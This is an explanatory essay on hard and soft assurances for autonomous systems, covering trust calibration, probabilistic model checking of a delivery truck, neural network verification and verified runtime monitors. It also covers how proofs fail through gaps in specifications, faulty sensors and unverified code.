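# Hard and soft assurances in autonomous systems: what formal proofs establish and what users can be told about trust

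## Two kinds of assurance and the trust they serve

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a drone surveying a field, a robot in a warehouse, or a car that drives itself. The people who build, license and work beside such systems want grounds for depending on them. Engineers call these grounds assurances, and they can be hard or soft. A *hard assurance* is structured evidence that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The strongest such evidence is a mathematical proof. A *soft assurance* is any property or behaviour of the system that raises or lowers a user's trust in it, such as a confidence figure on a screen, a spoken explanation, or the way a car slows before a blind corner.

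The terms "hard assurance" and "soft assurance" come from Brett Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed's *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (2019), a survey of research on trust in intelligent machines. Israelsen and Ahmed work on unmanned vehicles with human supervisors. They wanted to know what a vehicle could show or do to help a supervisor trust it to the right degree, and they called those things assurances. Specialists in verification and validation, who check systems against their specifications, already used the word for their own evidence, so Israelsen and Ahmed labelled that evidence "hard". They observed that it serves certification, but that users often cannot relate to it or use it to adjust their trust while the system is running. Soft assurances are meant to affect people's trust and what they do because of it. The survey's title quotes HAL 9000, the computer in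 *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose promise is an example of a soft assurance with nothing to support it. The survey covers only soft assurances.

An earlier version, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017), has a looser scheme. It groups verified, certified, interpretable and explainable systems together because these methods all aim for a user who trusts the system and behaves appropriately towards it. That grouping has some merit, because the two later definitions sort by different things. An assurance is hard because of the claim its evidence supports, and soft because of its effect on somebody's mind. A single theorem can therefore be a hard assurance in the certifier's file and also a soft one once a line about it appears on the supervisor's display. Israelsen and Ahmed accept this, writing that designers could in principle interpret proofs for users,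 though a proof in its raw form does not address its effect on trust.

The literature still uses the unqualified word "assurance" in both senses. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on robots, likewise uses assurance to mean the evidence and reasoning that support confidence in a robot's behaviour "under stated conditions". Both use the word in the certifier's sense. Yet a team that included Ahmed, in work that the engineering company Draper publicised, wrote of algorithms for "generating soft assurances" to manage trust. Readers of robotics papers therefore have to check whether the writer has a regulator or an operator in mind.

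Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, makes a good deal of this question of audience. A regulator needs to know that a system conforms to laws and standards. An operator needs to rely on it in the right cases, and that depends on the interface, on training and on familiarity as well as on test results. The public is different again. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised the fact that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. No regulator could do anything with that information, but a nervous passenger might. (Strictly, the signal came from the airline and not from the aircraft, so it sits at the edge of the definition of a soft assurance. It works in the same way, though: it moves trust and adds nothing to the evidence that the aircraft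 meets its specification.)

Tate also gives a reason to care about both kinds of assurance. He defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people paired with it will dependably use it correctly. A proof may do much to establish the first two conditions, but it does little to establish the third. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at that, so the car fails the third condition however well its software performs.

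### How an assurance reaches a decision

Israelsen and Ahmed describe the relation between user and machine as a loop. The system gives an assurance, which changes the user's trust. The user acts on that new level of trust, and then the system acts. Its action serves as a further assurance to the user, and the loop repeats.

Suppose a supervisor at a depot decides each morning whether to dispatch a self-driving delivery truck. One morning, the truck's display shows a clear route and high confidence, so the supervisor feels reassured and sends it out. The truck either returns on time or ends up in a ditch, and the supervisor keeps that outcome in mind when deciding the next morning.

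The designer controls only one link in the loop. Israelsen stressed in the 2017 version that no effect on a user's trust can force the user to behave in a particular way, because the user works with the machine, which does not control them. A lock that keeps the truck in the depot when it snows would take effect whatever the supervisor thought, but a warning about snow depends on the supervisor, who may be busy, sceptical or late.

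The survey takes its list of the parts of trust from research on people's trust in one another and in online shops. Some parts are slow to change, such as a person's general disposition to trust, which forms from childhood. Israelsen and Ahmed pick three for assurances to target: *competence*, whether the system can do the task; *predictability*, whether the user can tell what it will do; and *situational normality*, whether the circumstances are the ordinary ones. One can easily hold without another. A truck that stops at every set of roadworks is perfectly predictable but not very competent. A truck that is competent and predictable on its usual roads may meet a flood that makes its record there a poor guide. According to the survey, formally verified behaviour bears directly on competence and predictability.

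The survey arranges designed assurances on a range by how much the system's own functioning depends on them. At one end are assurances that are part of how the system works, such as a learning method that keeps a vehicle out of risky situations, which an onlooker sees as careful driving. At the other end are additions, such as a raw speed reading that the user must interpret alone. Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect these additions to influence behaviour as strongly as the built-in assurances do.

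Users also respond to signals that nobody designed. The survey gives the example of a wheeled robot that has a well-planned display of its intentions, but also has old tyres, or a large tool on its front end that makes it "look unsafe". The user may pay attention to the tyres instead of the display. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend studies with real users, but otherwise leave open how a designer could find such accidental assurances and keep them from outweighing the intended ones. Similarly, the truck supervisor's trust will never depend on the display alone, however carefully it is designed.

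### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system that could fail them. It applies only when something can go wrong. *Reliance* is what the user does: handing the system a task, following its advice, or taking over from it.

Scholars disagree about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a heavily cited review, describes a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The most widely used definition at the time, from research on organisations, treated trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Under both definitions, trust is a state of mind and reliance is an act, and other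 factors can affect whether one leads to the other.

Lee and See list several reasons an operator may trust automation and intend to use it, but not do so. The operator may have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much. For example, a supervisor with forty parcels of medicine to deliver and no spare driver will dispatch an autonomous truck even if they would rate their trust in it three out of ten on a questionnaire. Studies have also found that trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance on an AI system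 and actually following its advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI.

So a trust rating is weak evidence about whether someone will use a system, and vice versa. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim their assurances at behaviour, which anyone can observe, and be wary of aiming at trust, which researchers can only infer from self-reports or behaviour. This is sensible advice for measurement, but it overlooks that good behaviour can rest on a bad understanding. A supervisor who dispatches the truck every day without understanding its limits in bad weather will seem to use it appropriately as long as the weather stays good.

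Lee and See aim for *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. "Undertrust" is a safer word for the latter, because Israelsen and Ahmed cite research that treats distrust as distinct from low trust, with its own roots in wariness and fear.

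The corresponding faults of behaviour are misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* as overreliance on automation and *disuse* as its neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They used a third term, *abuse*, for the practice of designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

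### The truck and the 0.9 line

To say whether someone relies on a system too much, one needs to know what success is worth and what failure costs. Suppose that a successful delivery is worth 1 to the depot, that a failed one costs 9, and that keeping the truck at home brings in nothing and costs nothing. Write *p* for the chance that the truck succeeds. On average a dispatch then yields

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9,

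which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.9. That is the line for this truck and these stakes. If a failure cost only 1, the line would fall to 0.5, with no change in the truck at all.

For this decision, overtrust means believing that the chance of success is above 0.9 when it is below. If the chance is 0.85 and the supervisor believes it is 0.95, the supervisor sends the truck out and the depot loses 0.5 on average. Undertrust is the opposite error. If the chance is 0.95 and the supervisor believes it is 0.85, the truck stays in and the depot forgoes an average gain of 0.5. The average losses are equal in these two examples, but overtrust can do more harm. The depot loses 9 if it sends out a truck that is bound to fail, but forgoes only 1 if it holds back a truck that is certain to succeed.

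Some mistaken beliefs do no harm here. If a supervisor puts the chance at 0.99 when it is 0.93, Lee and See would count that as trust in excess of capability, but the supervisor sends the truck out either way, which is the right decision. The same error could matter if the decision were a graded one, such as how much cargo to load.

Trust can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the truck succeeds 97 times in 100 on dry days and 80 times in 100 in snow, and that one day in ten is snowy. Its overall success rate is about 0.95. A supervisor who assumes that rate every morning wrongly dispatches the truck whenever it snows. Over ten days, one of them snowy, dispatching every day earns 5.3 on average, while keeping the truck home in the snow earns 6.3. The supervisor's trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels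 of capability, and *temporal specificity*, which is how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An assurance that raised the supervisor's trust equally in all conditions would improve neither.

Set what the supervisor does against how the truck would fare, and there are four cases.

| | The truck would succeed | The truck would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor dispatches it** | Appropriate reliance: gains 1 | Over-reliance: loses 9 |
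| **Supervisor keeps it back** | Under-reliance: misses a gain of 1 | Appropriate refusal: avoids a loss of 9 |

Most experiments in this field concern advice rather than trucks, but the cases are the same, because a person follows or rejects a recommendation that is right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states that good reliance means relying on advice when it is helpful and not relying on it when it is unhelpful. Simple agreement is therefore a poor measure, since someone who accepts everything will score well with an accurate system without having judged anything.

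The table cannot distinguish relying on advice from happening to agree with it. If the supervisor already meant to keep the truck back because the customer had cancelled, a warning on the display had no part in the decision. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and ten of them used the plain four-way scheme, which has the same limitation. Ten others used a finer scheme from 2023, which records the person's own decision before the advice arrives and counts only the cases where the two differ. It treats switching from a wrong decision to correct advice as correct reliance on the system, and keeping a right decision despite wrong advice as correct reliance on oneself.

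Luck also affects outcomes, and the truck example shows this better than a quiz with an answer key. If the truck's true chance of success is 0.95, every dispatch is justified, yet one in twenty still fails on average. Over twenty mornings the depot expects nineteen gains of 1 and one loss of 9, a net gain of 10, but the failure counts as over-reliance in the table. Misuse and disuse mean relying on a system more, or less, than its performance warrants, and a single failure can't establish that a supervisor did either. Someone would have to know the truck's chance of success on the morning it left.

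## How a system is proved correct, and what the proof says

An engineer can calculate the truck's chance of success on a given morning from a mathematical description of the truck and its route, though nobody can observe that chance. *Formal verification* means proving or disproving mathematically that such a description, or a program, meets a specification. The engineer first writes the description, called the *model*, and then writes the specification in a language whose every phrase has an exact meaning. The engineer then runs a program called a checker, which returns either a proof that the model meets the specification or a *counterexample*, a run of the model that violates the specification. On a hard problem, the checker may run out of time or memory and return neither.

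### The truck's proof, step by step

Many models consist of states and the moves between them. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a robot on a grid of six squares. When the robot tries to move east from one of the squares, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

The delivery truck can be modelled with five states: it is at the first, second or third junction on its route, it has delivered, or it is stuck. Each time it attempts a junction, it passes with probability 0.90, waits and tries again with probability 0.08, and gets stuck for good with probability 0.02. What happens at one junction does not affect the next. The depot might take these probabilities from its own records. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) proposes simulating single actions on a small scale and using the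 results in a more abstract model.

Engineers usually write the specification in a *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. "Always" (written G) means that a condition holds at every step of a run, as in "the truck is always on the road". "Eventually" (written F) means that it holds at one or more steps, as in "the truck eventually delivers". When operators are combined, their order matters. "Always eventually at the depot" means that the truck keeps coming back forever, while "eventually always at the depot" means that at some point it comes back and never leaves again. A third operator, "until", expresses requirements such as staying out of a hazard until the goal is reached.

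None of these operators mentions chance. For that, the logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe has an operator P, for "with probability at least *p*". It adds up the probabilities of all the runs that satisfy a formula and compares the total with *p*. The truck's specification is then

P≥0.9 [ F *delivered* ],

or in words, "with probability at least 0.9, the truck eventually delivers". The threshold is the line from the depot's sums, above which sending the truck out pays on average.

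To check it, write *x* for the chance that the truck ever gets past a junction. Either it passes on this attempt, with probability 0.90, or it waits, with probability 0.08, and is then back where it started, with the same chance *x* as before. So

*x* = 0.90 + 0.08*x*, which gives *x* = 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978.

The truck must pass three junctions, so its chance of delivering is *x*³, or about 0.936. This exceeds 0.9, so the model meets the specification. With the depot's stakes, a dispatch gains 10 × 0.936 − 9, or about 0.36, on average.

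A realistic model may need millions of such equations. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the most common way to solve them is *value iteration*, which starts from a guess and applies the equations repeatedly. For the junction, starting from zero, the values run 0.90, 0.972, 0.9778, 0.9782 and so on. These values approach the true answer from below, so stopping early could not falsely prove that the chance is *at least* 0.9. But stopping early would also underestimate the chance of getting stuck, so it could falsely prove that this chance is *at most* some figure. Some newer versions of the method therefore guarantee how accurate the result is.

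The checker can also report the probability itself. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, this way. An engineer may well prefer the number to a bare "yes", since 0.936 shows how far the probability is above 0.9.

Now suppose that the customer wants delivery on every run, with no mention of probability. The checker returns a counterexample of a single step, in which the truck gets stuck at the first junction on its first attempt. If the customer asks for a probability of at least 0.95 instead, the model fails again, but no single run can show why. Three runs together can:

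| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stuck at the first junction on the first attempt | 0.0200 |
| Past the first, stuck at the second on the first attempt | 0.0180 |
| Past two, stuck at the third on the first attempt | 0.0162 |
| Total | 0.0542 |

These runs alone exceed the 0.05 that the customer would tolerate, so the outcomes of the other runs make no difference.

The specification can also leave out something the customer cares about. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a truck that waits for days at a junction before delivering still counts as a success. If the specification allows only three attempts over the whole route, the chance of delivering is 0.729, below the 0.9 threshold, because the truck would have to pass every junction first time. With four attempts, it is about 0.904, which just meets the threshold.

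### What testing cannot supply

The equation for *x* covers infinitely many runs. The truck might wait once at the first junction, or twice, or ten times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a hundred billion. No programme of test drives would come across that last run, and probably nobody would think to arrange it, but the calculation takes it into account along with all the rest. Testing can only show what happened on the runs that somebody tried, whereas a proof gives a conclusion about every run of the model, including those nobody thought to try. (Test drives do have an advantage of their own, which is that they involve the real truck and the real road.)

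Checking every state takes a lot of computation. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) identifies the main drawback of model checking as *state explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains parts. One truck has five states, but ten trucks have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and twenty trucks have about 95 trillion. Model checkers can treat many states at once, but engineers still have to leave out whatever they think is irrelevant to the specification.

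Engineers have also used model checking on the software of real robots. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions an earlier study that compared model checking with testing and two other kinds of analysis for finding bugs in the Executive, a component of an autonomous robot built at NASA's Ames Research Center.

### Building the controller from the specification

The truck model includes chance but no decisions. Most autonomous systems also make decisions, and a model with both is called a *Markov decision process*. In each state, the system picks an action whose results are uncertain. A rule for picking actions is called a *strategy*.

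Suppose the third junction has a side road that gets the truck through with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves it stuck. A truck that takes the side road has a delivery chance of about 0.909, and a truck that stays on the main road has the same 0.936 as before. An engineer can use the checker in two ways. In *verification*, the checker determines whether the specification holds under every strategy. It does for a threshold of 0.9, so the proof covers the truck whatever its software chooses. Verification fails for a threshold of 0.93 because of the side road. In *synthesis*, the checker looks for a strategy that meets the specification. Staying on the main road meets the 0.93 threshold, so the checker finds that strategy. The output is a controller that satisfies the specification in the model by construction, so nobody has to write one and then check it.

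Some robots use model checking to plan their work. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, describes a long-running project that put mobile robots in offices and care homes. Their control software repeatedly ran model checking as the map of the building changed, balancing several objectives at once. The survey also mentions underwater vehicles that collect data from networks of sensors. A typical instruction is to maximise the probability of inspecting three sensors, in any order, while avoiding some area. Temporal logic can state this in one line, so a programmer doesn't have to work out every order by hand.

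In 2016, *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* considered model checking too computationally demanding to use while a system runs. But the robots in offices show that planning on a modest map is feasible. The computation required depends on both the instruction and the map. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, it grows polynomially with the size of the model. It grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for the full logic, but only linearly for simple formulas, such as one for reaching a goal.

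### Theorem proving

An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers cannot check its possible states one by one. They can instead prove a theorem about its equations of motion, using software that checks each step. KeYmaera is a theorem prover built for systems that combine software with physical motion. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that KeYmaera breaks a system into parts and proves properties of each, automatically where it can and with a person's guidance elsewhere. That person often has to understand why the system is safe before the software can confirm that it is.

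ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, shows what such a theorem looks like. The system advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of a safety theorem about it, which in slightly simplified notation is

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [ ((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\* ] *nocol*.

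*L* is true when the current advisory will keep the aircraft safe indefinitely without a new one. The part in square brackets describes one round. The system either issues a new advisory that passes the test ?*L* or keeps the old one (*skip*), and then the aircraft accelerates and moves. The star means the round may repeat any number of times, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the aircraft starts in a safe situation, no sequence of advisories and movements, however long, leads to a collision.

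A proof of such a statement usually rests on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that each round preserves, so it stays true after any number of rounds. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* also shows that once the theorem is proved with the first of two formulas for *L*, its proof with the second follows easily.

"Safe" and "every run" both refer to the model. The models of ACAS X depend on assumptions such as how quickly the pilot reacts, and the theorem does not cover a pilot who reacts more slowly than assumed.

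### Putting bounds on a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of the system for unmanned aircraft, gives turning advice that its designers had stored in a table of more than two gigabytes. The table's size worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft hardware, so the designers explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training, so engineers can't tell what it will advise by reading through it.

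In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) explained why simulation was not enough. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, and it could give a wrong answer between any two tested points. The team therefore wrote a program, also called Reluplex, to search the whole range. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and the program looks for an input in the region that produces that output. If no such input exists, the property holds.

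The difficulty comes from the network's *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A very small network shows how checkers deal with them. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so a quick bound on their sum is 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. We can get a tighter bound by treating positive and negative *x* separately. One unit is zero in each case, so *y* is at most 1, which proves the claim.

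Every unit may need a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases, so the number can grow exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, which allows for up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex delayed splitting as long as possible, and Katz and colleagues often found that it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

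The program proved, for example, that one network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, anywhere in a specified region. It proved another property, about distant and slow intruders, for 41 of the 45 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a fault already seen in simulation, which the developers planned to remove by retraining.

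Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the specification had not allowed for that. A counterexample shows that the system does not meet its specification, and people then have to decide which to change.

Even the successful proofs are narrower than the ACAS X theorem, because they concern only the advice a network gives, not what happens to an aircraft that follows it. Katz and colleagues did not prove that the advice prevents collisions and left that to future work.

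### How large a network can be

Researchers measure progress in this field at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported thirteen tools and 30 sets. ACAS Xu has become one of the easier sets. Three tools settled all 186 of its questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

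The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits cases when the bounds are too loose, as in the small example above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. Some of the winner's results show that the field's methods work better on some problems than on others.

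| Task of the network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

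The number of parameters, the trained numbers inside a network, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The winner easily handled the largest network in the competition, partly because some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller but were harder to verify, because they contain arithmetic that is more difficult to analyze than ReLU units and because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easy ones.

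Most of the image questions are about *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input if every input within a set distance of it receives the same label. In the traffic sign set, no tool proved this for any of the 45 questions, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. The developer of a self-driving truck probably couldn't get such a proof for its sign recognition. Even a proof of robustness would not show that the label is correct, because a network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is still robust there if it gives every image within the set distance the same wrong label.

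Language models are even harder to prove correct. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a related method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models have. It tested whether the model's choice of next word, or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 2.0 produced no wrong guarantees in 450 test cases, but the headline success rate was 40%, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Because the safety factor itself has not been proved, the result is strong evidence rather than a proof like the one for the truck.

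The tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen entries in 2026, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer, and Agate gave 955, which its author traced to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding the input to the network and looking at the output, but there is no similar way to check a bare report of "proved". ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. A false proof would have been hard to detect on these questions, because the α,β-CROWN team had filtered out most of those with known counterexamples when it put the set together. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

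### A verified monitor around an unverified component

When a component is too complicated to verify, engineers can put a simple program, called a *monitor*, between it and the controls. The monitor checks each proposed action and overrides the unsafe ones, and the engineers prove that the monitor is enough to keep the system safe.

Suppose a neural network sets the truck's speed. The truck is travelling at 15 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks the network's output ten times a second, and at a constant speed the truck covers another 1.5 metres between checks. The monitor therefore lets the network hold this speed only if any stationary obstacle ahead is at least 24 metres away, and otherwise it brakes.

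The proof needs one invariant, that the gap is never shorter than the stopping distance. Holding speed preserves it, because the monitor allowed for the extra 1.5 metres. Braking also preserves it, because each metre travelled shortens the gap and the remaining stopping distance equally. If the invariant holds at the start, it always holds, and the truck never hits the obstacle. The proof holds however the network chooses a speed, even if the network is badly trained. It requires a correct measurement of the gap and brakes that work as the model assumes.

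The ACAS X theorem has a similar structure. The test ?*L* rejects any unsafe new advisory, and the theorem holds whatever method produced the advisory. In principle, a neural network could propose advisories and a monitor could apply the test.

A monitor of this kind can guarantee much less than the truck's first specification required. If the network is poor, the monitor may have to brake at every junction, and the truck will then meet its safety specification without delivering anything. To prove delivery as well, an engineer would need a model of how often the network proposes sensible actions.

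## Where the guarantee of a proof ends

Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, the proof about the truck's monitor depends on assumptions about how the truck's sensor and brakes work, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for the certification. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge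 proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because a reader has to trust only the statement and the checkers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and earlier in 2026 there was a short spike of bugs in the Lean kernel, the small program that every Lean proof has to pass, and in other checkers. Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by creating con-leche, a checker with a proof that, given the axioms of set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that con-leche and another independent checker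 had accepted the whole proof.

A proof about an autonomous vehicle depends on a sound statement of what is being proved and a sound proof checker. It also depends on claims about roads, sensors, brakes and weather, and no proof checker can verify that those are true.

### What the specification leaves out

Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot verify that a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when all four are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem, but a misstatement that happened to be true would be harder to notice.

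In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

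Specifications for software have similar gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The team found 16 bugs in more than eight months. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. None was in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the servers in agreement. Unverified systems have many bugs there, so the proofs evidently worked where they applied.

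One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a bank that acted on both copies of a withdrawal would charge the customer twice. IronFleet's code discards duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the changed program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider this behaviour part of what they had set out to prove. That is a fair defence of the proof, but if a programmer built a banking service on IronFleet and later broke those seven lines by accident, verification would not catch the mistake.

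The other error was in a test program for Chapar. The test should have confirmed that anyone who could see a post about a new photo could also see the photo. It mistakenly checked the post again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Reading a specification closely might reveal such gaps, but people find formal specifications hard to read. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose to see whether verification then fails. If it still succeeds, the specification may be missing something. For example, deliberately slowing the model truck would expose the missing deadline in its specification.

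### Where the model misdescribes the world

Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case with three users. The first wrote a placeholder in a record and then replaced it with a request. The second read the request and posted a reply. The network then delivered the placeholder a second time, and Chapar wrote it over the request. The third user saw a reply to a request that was no longer there, the kind of inconsistency Chapar was supposed to prevent. If a message was lost instead, users of the server that missed it would never see that update and might not see later ones either.

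Verdi's developers assumed that a request always arrives in one piece and that a crash never interrupts a write to disk. When a crash interrupted a write, the server could crash again each time it tried to recover.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code caused servers to crash or hang. That code was typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the proofs assumed to be correct. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs of this type in it. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that engineers should test the connecting code first. The researchers built tools for this, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

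### False inputs to a verified component

A verified component can behave exactly as proved and still cause harm if its input is wrong. Suppose the truck's distance sensor overstates distances by two metres. The monitor lets the neural network hold a speed of 15 metres per second when the reading is 24 metres, but the obstacle is 22 metres away. At the next check, a tenth of a second later, the gap is 20.5 metres. The monitor brakes, but the truck needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

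The engineer can repair this by raising the monitor's limit to 26 metres. The new proof depends on the sensor never overstating the gap by more than two metres. Only measurements of real sensors can support that claim, and they would have to cover dirty sensors and dark obstacles.

Verdi had a fault of this kind. Its servers used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, but did not check users' text for them. With carefully chosen text, a user could make the server read one command as two. The verified part then carried out a command that no user had properly issued, and the answers to later requests came in the wrong order, so a request for one record returned the contents of another.

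A common remedy for unreliable sensors is to install two. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two components each fail at most once in *n* uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² uses. Two sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would then both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if fog causes most of the misses and affects both sensors, they will often fail together, and the rate at which both miss could be close to one in a thousand.

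### Code, arithmetic and hardware

Engineers often prove a design correct and then write the program separately. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis considers the specification a great starting point, but observes that the finished code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions. The company sells software testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the bugs in Verdi, which also uses Raft, support it.

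Verdi's developers went further than most by verifying the code itself and having a tool translate it into an executable program. But one translated function crashed when it ran out of memory, because the proof did not cover memory use.

A computer's arithmetic can also differ from the model's. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to ten quadrillion gives ten quadrillion, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting ten quadrillion then gives 0, although the right answer is 1. A neural network adds and multiplies many thousands of numbers, and the accumulated rounding error can change the label of a borderline input.

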